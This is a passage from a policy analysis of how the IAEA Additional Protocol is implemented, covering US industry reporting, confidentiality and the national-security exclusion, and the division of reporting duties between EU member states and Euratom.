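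Meetings with the institute produced only "very rough parameters" of who would have to report, so the U.S. Department of Commerce decided to conduct a mandatory survey. According to the department, its officials started the mailing list from a cost study from 2000, the Energy Department's uranium statistics for 2002, and a 2003 survey by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory of research that might have to be declared. Of the 166 companies and organisations that replied, 119 said they had done possibly reportable work in the previous five years.

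This method suits companies that already appear in government publications better than it suits newcomers. BIS mentions no repeat of the survey in its 2014 or 2023 filings, and many of today's nuclear start-ups did not exist when Commerce drew up the mailing list. In both filings, BIS says that it and the NRC run seminars and publish guidance. In 2023 BIS also mentions advisory committees of industry leaders, but these advise on export controls, and a small laboratory is unlikely to have a member on one.

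BIS is more likely to notice a missing respondent in some activities than in others. For mines, it can check the Energy Department's survey of uranium producers and the names, addresses and statuses of mines that the Mine Safety and Health Administration collects every quarter. Both lists leave out some closed mines, and state governments hold many of the records on concentration plants. The lists would still give BIS a good chance of spotting an operating mine that had not reported.

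BIS names no comparable source for manufacturers. A machine shop that starts making reactor control rods would probably have customers in the nuclear industry who might mention the rule, but BIS cannot count on that. The IAEA can ask about places missing from the declaration, but it would first need some reason to suspect that one had been left out.

### Compliance reviews, records and penalties

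The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can review compliance by writing to anyone covered by its rules and asking for information. The recipient has 30 days to answer and may request an extension. In 2008 BIS expected to send 25 such requests a year and assumed that each would take 1.7 hours to answer, again based on experience with chemical plants. By 2014 it expected to send ten a year. The 2023 filing has no estimate for reviews, and BIS has not said in these filings how many it has carried out.

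Respondents must keep the records behind each report for three years from the deadline or the date they sent it, whichever is later, and BIS can inspect and copy them. At the planned pace of ten reviews a year, BIS would need about four years to review the forty or so locations that report to it, so some respondents could lawfully throw away their records before BIS asked for them.

A review can catch a known respondent who left out a project or gave a wrong output figure. BIS can also write to a company that has never reported, provided the rules cover the company's work. But it must already have some idea of what the company does, so it still has to find the company first.

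The 2006 Implementation Act sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. Agencies adjust civil maximums for inflation, which would put the current limit at roughly $40,000. That is nearly as much as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates all respondents together spend on reporting in a year. A criminal conviction can bring a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. BIS also wrote detailed procedures for these cases, which cover hearings, subpoenas, settlements and how outsiders can report a violation.

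No penalty under these rules appears to have become public. Respondents may be complying, or BIS may be correcting mistakes by letter, which would make sense since most mistakes are probably innocent. BIS may also rarely check for violations. Commerce has two half-time employees to collect the reports and compile the declaration, which probably leaves little time for investigations.

The threat of a penalty should still matter to a company that knows the rule and has lawyers, but it has little effect on a research group that has never heard of the protocol. A phone call from BIS would be more useful to such a group than a larger fine.

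BIS acknowledges in its 2021 proposal that people do not have to answer a federal request for information, and cannot be punished for ignoring it, unless the request carries a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. If BIS let its control number expire, a company facing a penalty for a missing report could use that in its defence.

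## United States: protecting business secrets and excluding national security activities

A company's report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may include where it makes reactor parts, roughly how many it makes, or who pays for its research. Other federal agencies also read the report, and much of it goes to the IAEA. American law limits who else can see this information and what inspectors can learn if they visit.

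When the United States accepted the protocol, it kept the right, which Germany and Japan do not have, to leave activities out of its declaration for national security reasons. Only federal agencies can use this right, so a company cannot invoke it to protect a trade secret.

### Who can read a report

The forms require little information. BIS wrote in 2008 that it had tried to collect only what the United States must declare. The forms contain no research results and only approximate output figures, so a competitor who saw one would learn that the work exists, which can be valuable in itself, but not how to copy it.

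Competitors also cannot get the forms through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The 2006 Implementation Act, in its U.S. Code section *Protection of confidentiality of information*, exempts everything the government acquires under the protocol. For reports under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the U.S. Code's *Freedom of Information Act exemption for certain Convention information* covers only confidential business information. A chemical company, unlike one reporting under the protocol, may therefore have to argue about which parts of its report are secret.

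The Senate Armed Services Committee had pressed for the broad exemption in a February 2004 letter. The letter appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the main public record of how officials expected the protocol to work in the United States.

The exemption makes it harder to find firms that should have reported but didn't. If the list were public, a rival or a journalist might notice that a firm was missing, and BIS has few other ways to find such firms. But a public list would also give a buyer for a foreign weapons programme the addresses of firms that make centrifuge parts. That is a good reason to keep names private, but a weaker reason to withhold totals, such as how many firms reported each activity.

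Once the declaration reaches Vienna, a company depends on the IAEA's duty of confidentiality under Article 15. The Bush administration told senators that the agency had recently tightened its rules and could now waive the legal immunity of an employee who leaked information, exposing that person to civil and criminal penalties. Staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee visited the agency's headquarters and its laboratory at Seibersdorf, and found that it took care to keep analysts from knowing for certain where a sample came from. The committee said the IAEA had a consistently good record of handling confidential information from the United States.

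The Senate's resolution, printed in the Congressional Record (2004), requires the president to tell Congress within 30 days of receiving persuasive evidence that an IAEA employee wilfully disclosed an American firm's business secrets and that the firm lost money as a result. The resolution provides no compensation for the firm.

### What inspectors may see

After the IAEA notifies the United States that its Board has approved an inspector, the government has three months to object. If it does not respond, the inspector counts as accepted, although the government can withdraw its acceptance later. The Implementation Act, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, also bars nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. American officials must accompany inspectors at all times. The company has no say in who comes, but it receives the inspectors' names and titles in advance.

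*Complementary Access* (2008), BIS's rules for visits in the Code of Federal Regulations, puts a Commerce official in charge of this escort, called the host team. The company first briefs visitors for up to an hour on the safety, environmental and security rules they must follow, and may add an overview of the location and its work. Inspectors may then look around, use radiation detectors, take measurements and some samples, and read relevant records. The host team leader consults the company and then decides which areas the inspectors see.

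Under managed access, the host team can remove papers from offices and cover displays, stores or equipment to protect commercial secrets. In a separate arrangement of June 1998, the United States and the IAEA listed further measures for protecting national security. These include logging off computers, limiting instruments and samples to the purpose of the visit and, in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into part of a location. The Senate noted that the list was illustrative, so the government can use other measures.

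Some records are closed by default:

- prices, personnel files and patent data
- financial data, except on production
- sales and marketing data, except on shipments
- records kept to comply with environmental or workplace-safety rules
- research data, except what the respondent has reported on form AP-3 or AP-4

Those two forms do not require results, so inspectors normally do not see a laboratory's notebooks. However, the host team leader can show them any of these records if that is "appropriate and necessary" for the visit. Inspectors may not take away a document, photograph or sample without the team's consent.

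If these measures keep inspectors from checking what they came to check, the host team must make every reasonable effort to give them another way to do it. For example, a maker of rotor tubes might cover its winding machine and show the inspectors its shipping records instead. If the records matched the declared output, the inspectors could confirm it without seeing the process.

Inspectors may not see technical information covered by American arms export rules without the government's prior authorisation. The company must tell the host team about any such technology as soon as practicable after hearing of the visit.

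### Consent, warrants and safety inspectors

BIS must give the company written notice of a visit, including the visit's purpose, the planned activities and the reason for choosing that location. The company has four hours to consent. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses or the company does not answer in time, BIS asks a federal judge for an administrative search warrant.

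A refusal is unlikely to delay the visit for long, because the judge must act promptly on the government's affidavit and hears only the government's side unless the government asks otherwise. But the government must explain to the judge why it chose the location. The warrant can limit what inspectors do, and it must name the IAEA's team and the American officials who have to show credentials, according to the U.S. Code's *Consents, warrants, and complementary access* (2021).

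Timing could be a bigger problem for the government than for the company. The IAEA may give only 24 hours' notice, and the company's four hours count toward that. If the warrant for a factory or laboratory arrived too late, the protocol would still let the United States try to satisfy the IAEA by other means. Inspectors already at a site may ask to see another building there with two hours' notice or less. Officials can then enter without consent or a warrant, to the extent that the Fourth Amendment's constitutional limits on searches allow.

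To keep nuclear visits from turning into safety inspections, Congress also barred employees of the Environmental Protection Agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Mine Safety and Health Administration from taking part in visits to private locations. Otherwise, a mine owner with a ventilation problem would have a reason to refuse entry or not to report the mine at all. The ban covers only participation in visits, so BIS can still use the mine-safety agency's quarterly data to look for mines that have not reported.

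### One respondent's objections

The only respondent to BIS's draft rule in 2008 was worried about secrecy. The respondent objected, among other things, that the draft contained no clear standard for what counts as confidential business information and no indication of who decides. The respondent suggested letting the operator of each location identify it.

BIS replied that the decision was "in the first instance" the owner's or operator's responsibility, and that the company would have several opportunities to speak up. An advance team might come to help it prepare, and the host team leader had to consult it before letting inspectors look around. Some records were also closed by default.

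This reply is incomplete because, although the company can identify its secrets first, the host team leader makes the final decision about both records and what inspectors see. There is no standard for settling a disagreement. For example, a company might consider the layout of a production line its most valuable secret, while the leader thinks the inspectors need to see it. The company could object, but the rules on the conduct of visits provide no appeal.

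The respondent also complained that BIS had defined managed access without explaining how to carry it out. BIS answered that the measures would vary by location, that it would work out a plan with each company when one was needed, and that companies did not have to prepare one in advance. It added that the respondent's site came under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and that the respondent should ask that agency. Sites that the IAEA has selected for safeguards, however, must have a managed access or security plan at all times.

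BIS was right that a single plan would not suit both a mine and a centrifuge workshop, but its answer works only if there is time to prepare. When the IAEA gives only 24 hours' notice, the availability of an advance team "may be limited", according to the rules, and a small company may have to decide on its own what to cover. A few worked examples in the handbook would have helped without binding anyone, though IAEA visits are so rare that leaving them out has probably done little harm. Still, a company with a valuable process would be wise to write its own plan or ask the government to negotiate an arrangement with the IAEA for that location, which the rules allow.

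In the remaining objection, the respondent feared that an export report might disclose the internal components of enrichment equipment. BIS replied that export reports now came under the NRC, which would list the categories to use and so decide how much detail the reports included.

### The right to leave things out

Companies can limit what inspectors see, but they still have to report. The U.S. government can use the national security exclusion to leave an activity out of the declaration altogether.

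Article 1.b of the American protocol lets the United States exclude any measure that it decides would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to locations or information associated with them. The protocol does not define that phrase. Linton Brooks, then head of the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons complex, told senators in January 2004 that the United States could use the exclusion without explanation and that the IAEA had no right to challenge it. He also said that it was "not a national inconvenience exemption" and that avoiding the trouble of filling in a form was not a good enough reason to use it.

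In April 2002 Kenneth Brill, the US ambassador to the IAEA, wrote to the agency that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of its rights. It would supply information only on unclassified activities that it could show inspectors in enough detail for them to check. States such as Japan, by contrast, must declare a factory even if managed access limits what inspectors see there. The IAEA did not answer Brill's letter, and Senate staff who asked about it in Washington and Vienna found no sign of a negative reaction.

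The Senate attached two conditions to its consent. Before ratifying, the president had to certify that within 180 days the government would have regulations on the exclusion, guidance on managed access, and trained security staff at any declared location with national security significance. He also had to certify that the government would by then have completed the necessary vulnerability assessments, which are studies of what an inspector could learn from a visit. Officials had done ten of these in 1999 and 2000, but told senators that the assumptions behind them no longer held.

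The regulations had to follow principles that the administration had shown to the committee in a classified study, so outsiders can't compare the government's use of the exclusion with the principles the Senate relied on.

In 2006 Congress required the government to use part of its right to exclude national security activities. Section 8161 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code bars the government from including any current or former Defense or Energy Department location of direct national security significance in its declaration, or opening such a location to IAEA inspection. It also bars the government from providing information of direct national security significance about any location associated with the two departments' activities, which can include a contractor's factory. A president could not relax these restrictions unless Congress changed the law.

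Congress also restricted environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil and water to look for traces of nuclear material. The president must first determine that a proposed sample would help the IAEA detect hidden activities in a state without nuclear weapons and would not expose national security secrets. Setting a good example for other countries is not a valid reason to approve a sample.

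### How the Defense Department reviews private reports

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 2060.03* (2019), which replaced a version from November 2008, contains the most detailed public procedure for using the exclusion. It defines "direct national security significance" very broadly, as covering any current or former defence activity associated with a military, national security or homeland defence capability, including maintenance, infrastructure and personnel. It also covers places that the department only funds or uses, so a university laboratory with a defence grant could qualify. The department has decided in advance not to declare any of its own activities.

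The Pentagon's review also covers firms that do no defence work. Suppose a company makes zirconium tubes for civil reactors next to a naval shipyard and sends its form to BIS by 31 January. The Pentagon's Nuclear Treaty Manager then requests the information that Commerce, the NRC and the Energy Department have collected (a "data call" in the instruction). The manager checks the information with those agencies and passes it to the armed services, military commands and defence agencies.

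Each of them has 60 calendar days to review the proposed entries. In this example, the Navy would check whether the entry itself reveals anything sensitive, and whether an inspector on the way to the workshop could see into the yard. It may ask BIS or the company for more information. If the entry is not connected with anything of national security significance, the Navy must approve it.

If the Navy lacks essential information, it must exclude the entry until it has enough to decide. This can happen even when the company has filled out its form correctly, because the form requires only a brief description and an output figure, which may be too little for a security officer who wants to know about sight lines. Keeping the forms brief protects business secrets but can make an exclusion more likely.

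The Navy can also exclude the workshop simply because of where it is. The department applies the exclusion to any place whose "proximity to or association with" a defence location could lead to IAEA access to that location. The instruction does not set a distance. Its general policy is to use managed access as far as possible, and the Navy might decide that a covered van and a side entrance would be enough. If it were not confident they would be, it would exclude the workshop from the declaration.

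The treaty manager collects the exclusions and sends the list to Commerce, and separate interagency procedures deal with any disagreement. The instruction does not require anyone to tell the company about the exclusion. A company that has filled in its form correctly may therefore wrongly believe that the IAEA knows about its factory.

An activity that passes the review and is declared can still be excluded later. The armed services may request this at any time, for a set period or indefinitely, if operations, threats or security requirements have changed.

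The department can also use the exclusion during a visit. Its members on the host team first try managed access or another way of meeting the IAEA's request. If they conclude that this will not protect a defence location, they withhold their agreement and refer the matter to a higher level. If the treaty's deadlines leave no time to settle the matter, which could easily happen with 24 hours' notice, they must apply the exclusion until it is settled.

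### Fitting two 60-day periods into 104 days

Private reports are due on 31 January and the declaration on 15 May, which leaves 104 days, or 105 in a leap year. The Defense review may take 60 of those days. The Implementation Act also requires the president to tell Congress, at least 60 days before submitting changes to the IAEA, which locations and activities he intends to add or remove.

These periods cannot overlap because the president must certify, in the notice to Congress, that every agency with a security interest in an entry has examined it. The Department of Defense likewise requires its reviewers to finish before the update goes to Congress. Together the two periods could take 120 days, 16 more than are available.

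| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 January | Companies' reports for 2026 are due |
| 16 March | Last day to notify Congress of additions and removals |
| 1 April | Defense review ends, if it starts on 31 January and takes 60 days |
| 15 May | Declaration is due at the IAEA |

To meet both deadlines, the government has 44 days for everything that comes before the notice. BIS has to read and compile the paper forms, Defense and the other agencies have to review them, and someone has to write the report to Congress. If Defense needed its full 60 days, it would have to begin by 15 January, before most respondents had to send anything.

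The Senate Foreign Relations Committee anticipated this problem. The Senate's 1980 resolution approving the earlier safeguards agreement required the president to give Congress 60 days' notice before adding a facility to the list open to inspection. The committee left that requirement out of its 2004 resolution on the protocol because officials might not finish the annual declaration until shortly before it was due. It asked only for notice "in advance", and gave Congress the following 60 days to reject an addition by joint resolution. That period could continue after the declaration had gone to Vienna. Two years later, Congress nevertheless required 60 days' prior notice in the Implementation Act.

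Neither the Act nor the Defense instruction contains a timetable that reconciles the two periods. The most likely explanation is that Defense usually finishes early, because sixty days is a maximum and most entries are the same from one year to the next. The quarterly export declarations support this. The government's deadline for them is only 45 days after the exporters', so if the government meets it, Defense must be able to finish in less than sixty days.

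The notice to Congress also covers only additions and removals. A new output figure for a known factory would presumably not need the 60 days' notice, so officials could handle the few new locations first and leave routine updates until April. A new research project at a known laboratory is harder to postpone, because the Act covers added activities as well as added places. The government could also hold a late entry back for a year, or send the declaration late. BIS acknowledged in 2021 that it generally could not process respondents' corrections in time, which suggests that the schedule has little spare time.

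The default rule makes the tight calendar matter more, because when a security officer still has an unanswered question in mid-March, the safe course is to exclude the entry. The IAEA cannot tell whether such an omission protects a real secret, and it has no right to ask.

### A condition of consent or a gesture

Richard Lugar, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate that the exclusion was "crucial to U.S. acceptance" of the protocol. His committee approved the resolution by 19 to 0. The Armed Services Committee backed the treaty because it considered the exclusion and managed access sufficient to protect military secrets, so the Senate seems unlikely to have agreed without them. Because the NPT allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, the IAEA has no reason to search the country for a hidden programme. According to Brooks, fewer states would have accepted protocols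 of their own if the United States had refused one.

There is also good evidence, much of it from the same officials, that the American declaration is largely symbolic. The administration told the committee that the protocol's purpose in a nuclear-weapon state was not to check that the state's declaration was complete. It did not expect the IAEA to "waste scarce resources" on such a state. The American government had requested every IAEA inspection held in the United States since 1993. In the U.S. Code's *Findings* on the protocol, Congress describes American participation as "completely voluntary" and intended to encourage other countries.

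In 2004 Defense Department officials expected to spend $13 million to $18 million a year implementing the protocol for four years and $6 million to $9 million a year after that, mainly on vulnerability assessments. Even $6 million is about 140 times BIS's later estimate of what all respondents together spend on reporting each year. The Congressional Budget Office put the recurring cost to all federal agencies at $10 million to $15 million a year, mostly for protecting national security and companies' secrets.

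Lugar's argument justifies having an exclusion, but not everything in the Defense instruction. A state with nuclear weapons needs to hide its weapons work, but that does not justify omitting a civil tube factory from the declaration just because a reviewer ran out of time or lacked a floor plan. Such an omission comes close to the exemption for inconvenience that Brooks said the United States had not asked for.

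For companies, though, the gesture has some practical effect. Germany and Japan wanted American industry to carry the same burdens as their own, and the tube maker does the same kind of paperwork as its foreign competitors, even if its entry is never sent to the IAEA. It may avoid an IAEA visit that a Japanese factory would have to accept, but this is a small advantage because such visits are rare in the United States.

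There is no public figure for how much of the private sector's reporting the exclusion removes. The Defense Department could easily work it out, because its reviewers must record whether they excluded an entry to prevent access, for lack of information, or both. Publishing those totals each year, without names or places, would reveal very little to a foreign intelligence service. If the department removed two private entries a year, the declaration would include nearly everything civil industry reported. Thirty removals, mostly for lack of information, would give BIS good reason to add a question or two to its forms.

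## European Union: reporting to Euratom and to national authorities

A company in the European Union may have to report to its own government, to the European Commission or to both, depending mainly on whether it holds nuclear material. An American company sends its report to a single address in Washington, whichever agency has authority over it.

The Commission is involved because of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six countries founded in 1957 to develop civil nuclear power together. Euratom has the same members and institutions as the EU but a separate treaty, which requires the Commission to ensure that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its intended use.

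### Accounts the Commission already kept

To do that job, the Commission needs accounts from everyone who holds uranium, thorium or plutonium. Its regulations have required them since 1959, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023). These regulations bind companies directly, without needing a national law. In the preamble to Euratom's safeguards agreement with the IAEA (reproduced on the Latvian legislation website Likumi.lv), the member states say they have assigned regulatory powers to their common institutions.

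Under the current rules, a nuclear operator sends the Commission a monthly report of changes in its stock of nuclear material, even when there are none. It also counts the whole stock every year and sends the result within 30 days.

When the Additional Protocol took effect on 30 April 2004, the European Commission already knew who held nuclear material, where and how much. It had no list of factories that made reactor control rods, or of universities that studied reprocessing without using uranium. Euratom's safeguards regulations cover people who run installations for nuclear material, but much of what the protocol added concerns people who have no nuclear material.

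The protocol came into force more than five years after Euratom, the 13 member states without nuclear weapons and the IAEA signed it on 22 September 1998. It could take effect only once Euratom and each of those states had told the IAEA that it had completed its own procedures.

The Commission's rules were not ready for the first declaration, which was due in late October 2004, 180 days after the protocol entered into force. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2005), which set out what sites had to send, dates from February 2005. For the first round, governments presumably relied on national law or on the sites' goodwill.

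### Who declares what

The Euratom version of the protocol, published in the EU's Official Journal as the European Commission's *Additional Protocol* (1999), keeps the model protocol's list of subjects and divides them between Euratom and the states.

| Subject | Who declares it to the IAEA |
|---|---|
| State-backed research without nuclear material | The state |
| Private research on enrichment, reprocessing or certain waste | The state, which must make "every reasonable effort" |
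| Manufacturing on the Annex I list | The state |
| Exports of equipment on the Annex II list | The state |
| Ten-year plans for the fuel cycle | The state |
| Uranium mines, and uranium and thorium concentration plants | Euratom |
| Stocks, exports and imports of impure uranium and thorium | Euratom |
| Nuclear material exempted from safeguards | Euratom |
| Buildings on sites | Both |
| Certain waste on which safeguards have ended | Both |

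Euratom declares mostly what its own accounts already cover, and the states declare activities that involve no nuclear material. Both declare sites, because a reactor may share its site with offices and workshops that hold no nuclear material.

This division left governments to find private research, the hardest part of the search. Germany, which had warned during the negotiations that such research would be hard to trace, is still responsible for finding its own.

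The export item covers only equipment that leaves the Community, but an extra annex also requires each state to declare transfers to other member states. A company that sends control rods from Germany to Spain makes no customs declaration, so its government needs to get the information from the company. Euratom must likewise declare transfers of impure uranium and thorium between member states.

The wording also seems to leave a gap for research funded by the EU. Suppose a university studies a new reactor coolant on an EU research grant and uses no nuclear material. No state has funded the project, and reactor research without state backing does not have to be declared. The extra annex makes Euratom responsible for the Commission's own laboratories, the Joint Research Centre, but contains nothing about grants to anyone else. The gap is probably small in practice, because many European universities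 are public and a government that reads the clause broadly would declare the project anyway.

### When a government hands its share to the Commission

A government can entrust some of its duties to the Commission. It informs the other parties in a side letter, and the Commission tells them that it accepts. The protocol does not list the states that do this, since each decides for itself, and it does not specify which duties a letter must cover. A company therefore has to ask its national authority where to send its report.

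The option makes most sense for a country with little nuclear industry. Its government might have only a few laboratories to ask, and would otherwise have to train officials to prepare a nearly empty declaration.

For a company, the change could mean only that it sends the same information to a different address. But a side letter is a notice between governments, Euratom and the IAEA, and cannot by itself oblige a private firm to answer. The Commission's regulation does not oblige a firm without nuclear material to answer either, so the government would probably still need a national law to make such a firm, for example a control-rod maker, respond.

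Euratom's sanctions would have little effect on such a firm. Under the treaty they range from a warning to the withdrawal of nuclear material, which would not threaten a machine shop that has none. The protocol does not change the existing responsibilities of Euratom and its members, so a government that sends a side letter presumably remains responsible for a missing entry.

### Describing a site with several occupants

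The two authorities have to work together on sites. The current rules are in *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which replaced the 2005 regulation on 6 July 2025 and kept most of its arrangement for sites.

The member state appoints a person, company or other body as the representative for each site. The representative collects descriptions of the buildings and sends them to the Commission by 1 April each year. That leaves 44 days before the declaration is due, less than half the time American officials have.

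For example, a site might consist of a university's research reactor, a waste store run by a separate company, and a chemistry building with no nuclear material. If the government appoints the university's reactor manager as the site's representative, the manager must gather the descriptions of all three on time. The university is responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the reactor's description, the waste company for that of the store, and the government for that of the chemistry building.

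This protects the manager from blame for other people's mistakes, but it makes the government responsible for a description that it may not have written and does not send. A careful official would want to read the entry before it goes to the Commission, and perhaps visit the building. The regulation also gives the representative no explicit power over the neighbours, so if a tenant refuses to answer, the government has to step in.

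The form has an entry for each building, with the number of floors, the floor area, the use and, if they are not obvious, the main contents. The entry must also mention any earlier use that could help explain other information, such as the results of environmental samples. If the chemists' building housed a uranium laboratory in the 1960s, an inspector's swab might still pick up traces, which the university would be wise to explain in advance. After the first year, the representative reports only changes. The Commission may ask for more detail, which is due within 15 days.

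The representative must send all this electronically. Operators must also send their accounts and the questionnaires describing their installations electronically. The Commission provides templates online.

The move to the new forms is only partly complete. The new site form has applied since 16 December 2025, but operators will use the 2005 formats for their monthly accounts until 16 October 2028. The current guidance, the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005), gives operators non-binding advice on the old regulation. In a statement on the new regulation, published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission promised updated guidelines before the new accounting forms start and said that the 2005 guidelines would apply until then.

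### Lighter duties for small holders

Many holders of nuclear material have very little of it. A hospital may use depleted uranium as shielding, and a university may keep a few bottles of uranium salts. The 2025 regulation lets such holders report less often if they stay within these limits:

- 350 kilograms of depleted uranium
- 200 kilograms of thorium
- 100 kilograms of natural uranium
- 1 kilogram of low-enriched uranium
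- 5 grams of high-enriched uranium
- 5 grams of plutonium

A holder with several kinds of material works out what percentage of each limit it holds and adds the percentages. A laboratory with 50 kilograms of depleted uranium and 10 kilograms of natural uranium is at about 24 percent. If it acquired a 4-gram plutonium source, it would reach 104 percent and have to notify the Commission immediately.

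A small holder whose stock does not change sends one report a year and a list of its items, both by 31 January, instead of monthly reports. If the stock changes, the holder must report by the middle of the following month.

A government can also ask the Commission to let it take over the reporting for a group of small holders. The national authority then sends the Commission a single set of accounts, but it must be able to show what each holder has. The whole group can count as one site. Its combined stock may not exceed one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to more sensitive material. One effective kilogram equals 10 tonnes of natural uranium or one kilogram of plutonium.

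This arrangement is roughly the reverse of a side letter, because the national authority does work that the holders and the Commission would otherwise do. It suits a government that already licenses hospitals and laboratories for radiation safety and knows where they are.

### A control-rod maker and a chemistry laboratory

If a member state collects declarations itself, a machine shop that makes control rods reports to a national authority because it has no nuclear material. This authority may be the nuclear regulator, such as Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK). It needs the shop's location and the scale of its operations. The Commission is not involved unless the shop is part of a nuclear site.

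National law sets the deadline for the shop's report, since the protocol sets deadlines only for the state. The state declares exports every quarter, so the shop has to report foreign sales more often than it reports its output. This probably includes sales to other EU countries, although the annex covering those sales does not mention a separate deadline.

If the IAEA has a question about the shop that the state cannot resolve, it may request a visit. It notifies the state, and only the state has the right to send officials to accompany the visit. For a reactor site or a mine, the IAEA must also notify the Commission. The state negotiates managed access too, and it can indicate in its declaration where this might be needed. A shop that wants to protect a process should therefore say so in its report, because the short notice before a visit leaves little time to raise it later.

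In a state with a side letter, the shop would send the same information to the Commission if the letter covered manufacturing. National officials might still handle visits, because the protocol requires the state to provide access and the Commission has no obvious power to enter a factory that holds no nuclear material.

Suppose the chemistry group from the American example, which tests a reprocessing solvent on rare-earth metals, works at a European university. The government's duty to declare the project is again weaker if a company pays for it. National law determines whether the university must answer the government's questions.

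If the group replaces the rare earths with depleted uranium, the project is no longer in the research part of the state's declaration, and the university has to account to the Commission for the uranium. If the university has never held nuclear material, it must also send the Commission a questionnaire at least 200 days before the first delivery. The rule has no stated exception for small holders, so for a doctoral student to receive 100 grams in September, the university would need to send the questionnaire in February or March. The university may avoid the wait by joining a national group, because the authority can update the list of members when it sends in the yearly stock count.

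A side letter could make private research harder to find. A ministry of science at least knows its own universities and may hear about their industrial partners, while the Commission has less contact with them. If a government hands the Commission the duty to make "every reasonable effort" and then stops looking itself, the Commission may have no better method than writing to addresses the government supplies.

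The protocol does not require governments or the Commission to publish how many projects and factories they declare. Published yearly totals for each country would allow side-letter states to be compared with similar states that collect declarations themselves. If the side-letter states declared much less private research, the Commission would have good reason to check how it looks for such research.

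### Secrets that pass through two authorities

The machine shop's report normally goes to the national authority, where national law protects it, and then to the IAEA, whose confidentiality rules then apply.

In the European Union, a site's report goes to the Commission, which may pass it on to the IAEA. The Euratom Treaty also requires operators to notify their national authorities of what they send to the Commission. The Commission's copy is covered by its own security rules, and the national authority's copy by national law. The information has to be sent in a way that satisfies both sets of rules, so in effect the stricter of the two applies.

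The 2025 regulation also has a recital under which the Commission should make "every effort" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. Member states seem to have added it during the negotiations, since it appears as an insertion in the June 2024 draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2024). A recital explains a law's purpose and does not normally create a duty of its own, so a company would do better to rely on the binding security rules.

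These arrangements are sound as written, but sharing information with another reader still creates another way for it to leak. This matters less than it might because a site report describes buildings and their uses, while the more commercially sensitive reports from manufacturers usually do not go through the Commission.

### What the Commission's evaluation can show

The Commission completed an evaluation of the 2005 regulation in 2022, using contributions from 85 operators and 23 national authorities and the views of the European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA), a network of specialists. The Commission concluded that the regulation had largely worked, and had done so efficiently, but had become less effective as technology changed.

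The evaluation recommended asking for less detail about material of little use for weapons, making better provision for small holders and using more digital tools. The 2025 regulation adopted most of these recommendations, including the option for national groups of small holders, which some governments were already using.

The evaluation, however, is weak evidence of the protocol's burden. The Commission was assessing its own system, and its summary, unlike the American filings, gives no hours or costs. The summary also has no figures on late, wrong or missing reports, so readers can learn little from it about compliance. The Commission held no public consultation and did no impact assessment for the new regulation, partly because safeguards information is sensitive.

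The larger problem is that the Commission consulted operators who were subject to the regulation because they held nuclear material. A control-rod maker or a laboratory without uranium had no reason to take part, even though the protocol created a new duty for them.

For the 2025 regulation, the European Commission proposed in December 2023 that companies also report nuclear equipment, technology and non-nuclear materials covered by Euratom's agreements with supplier countries. By June 2024 the Council of the European Union, which represents member governments, was working on a text that excluded these items, and the final regulation leaves them out.

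The proposal would have given the Commission reports on some of the equipment that states declare under the protocol, which could have helped it notice a missing export. But the supplier agreements serve a different purpose and have their own lists, so a company might have had to report the same shipment twice, in two formats. The Council's decision kept the two systems separate, which avoided this overlap but gave up a possible check on completeness.

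### France as a nuclear-weapon state

France has its own protocol, which took effect on the same day as the one for the other members. French operators account to the Commission for civil nuclear material, but the regulation does not apply to material or installations France has assigned to defence. France and the Commission agree on special procedures for installations that may be needed for defence. French sites do not have to send building descriptions or give the Commission advance notice of waste processing. A civil fuel plant in France therefore keeps much the same accounts as one in Sweden but has less to report under the protocol.

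### Does Euratom save work or duplicate it?

The best evidence that Euratom saves work comes from the United Kingdom, which had to replace it. Until the end of 2020, British operators sent their accounts to the Commission. The country also had a joint protocol with Euratom and the IAEA, in force since April 2004 (the text is in the UK Government's *Protocol Additional* (2005)). Leaving Euratom meant Britain needed its own safeguards regulations, a domestic system to receive the accounts, and a new safeguards agreement and protocol with the IAEA. Britain signed the agreement and protocol on 7 June 2018, and they took effect at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, according to the legal database Lexaris.

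The domestic system started at the same time. The UK Government paid for it until the end of March 2022 and planned to recover the cost from the industry after that. In Euratom, the Commission pays for its safeguards work from the EU budget and can reimburse operators for special services. Dealing with a single national system did not obviously reduce British operators' paperwork, and they faced a possible new charge.

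Euratom also saves governments some work with the IAEA. When Euratom accepts or rejects an IAEA inspector, its decision applies to all 26 member states without nuclear weapons. Otherwise, each government would have to make its own decision. Small countries probably benefit most, since they can share the Commission's specialists and use a side letter to delegate some of their remaining work to the Commission.

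The British case is much less informative about companies without nuclear material. In a state that collects its own declarations, a control-rod maker has to report only to its own government, as it would if Euratom did not exist. It gains almost nothing from the Commission's accounts.

Duplicate reporting is most likely at a company that both handles nuclear material and carries out Annex I activities. Suppose a fuel plant makes its own zirconium tubes in a building on its site. The plant accounts to the Commission for its uranium, and the site representative sends the Commission a description of the tube workshop. Because tube-making is an Annex I activity, the company must also report it to its government, and it must notify the government of its communications with the Commission. The workshop therefore appears in reports to two authorities, with different dates and probably different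 forms.

The overlap has some value for the IAEA, which can compare the two accounts of the workshop. If the site description shows a storeroom and the state's declaration shows a tube factory, somebody may have made a mistake or left something out. It may also be that one form was filled in before the machines arrived, and the company would then have to spend time explaining the difference.

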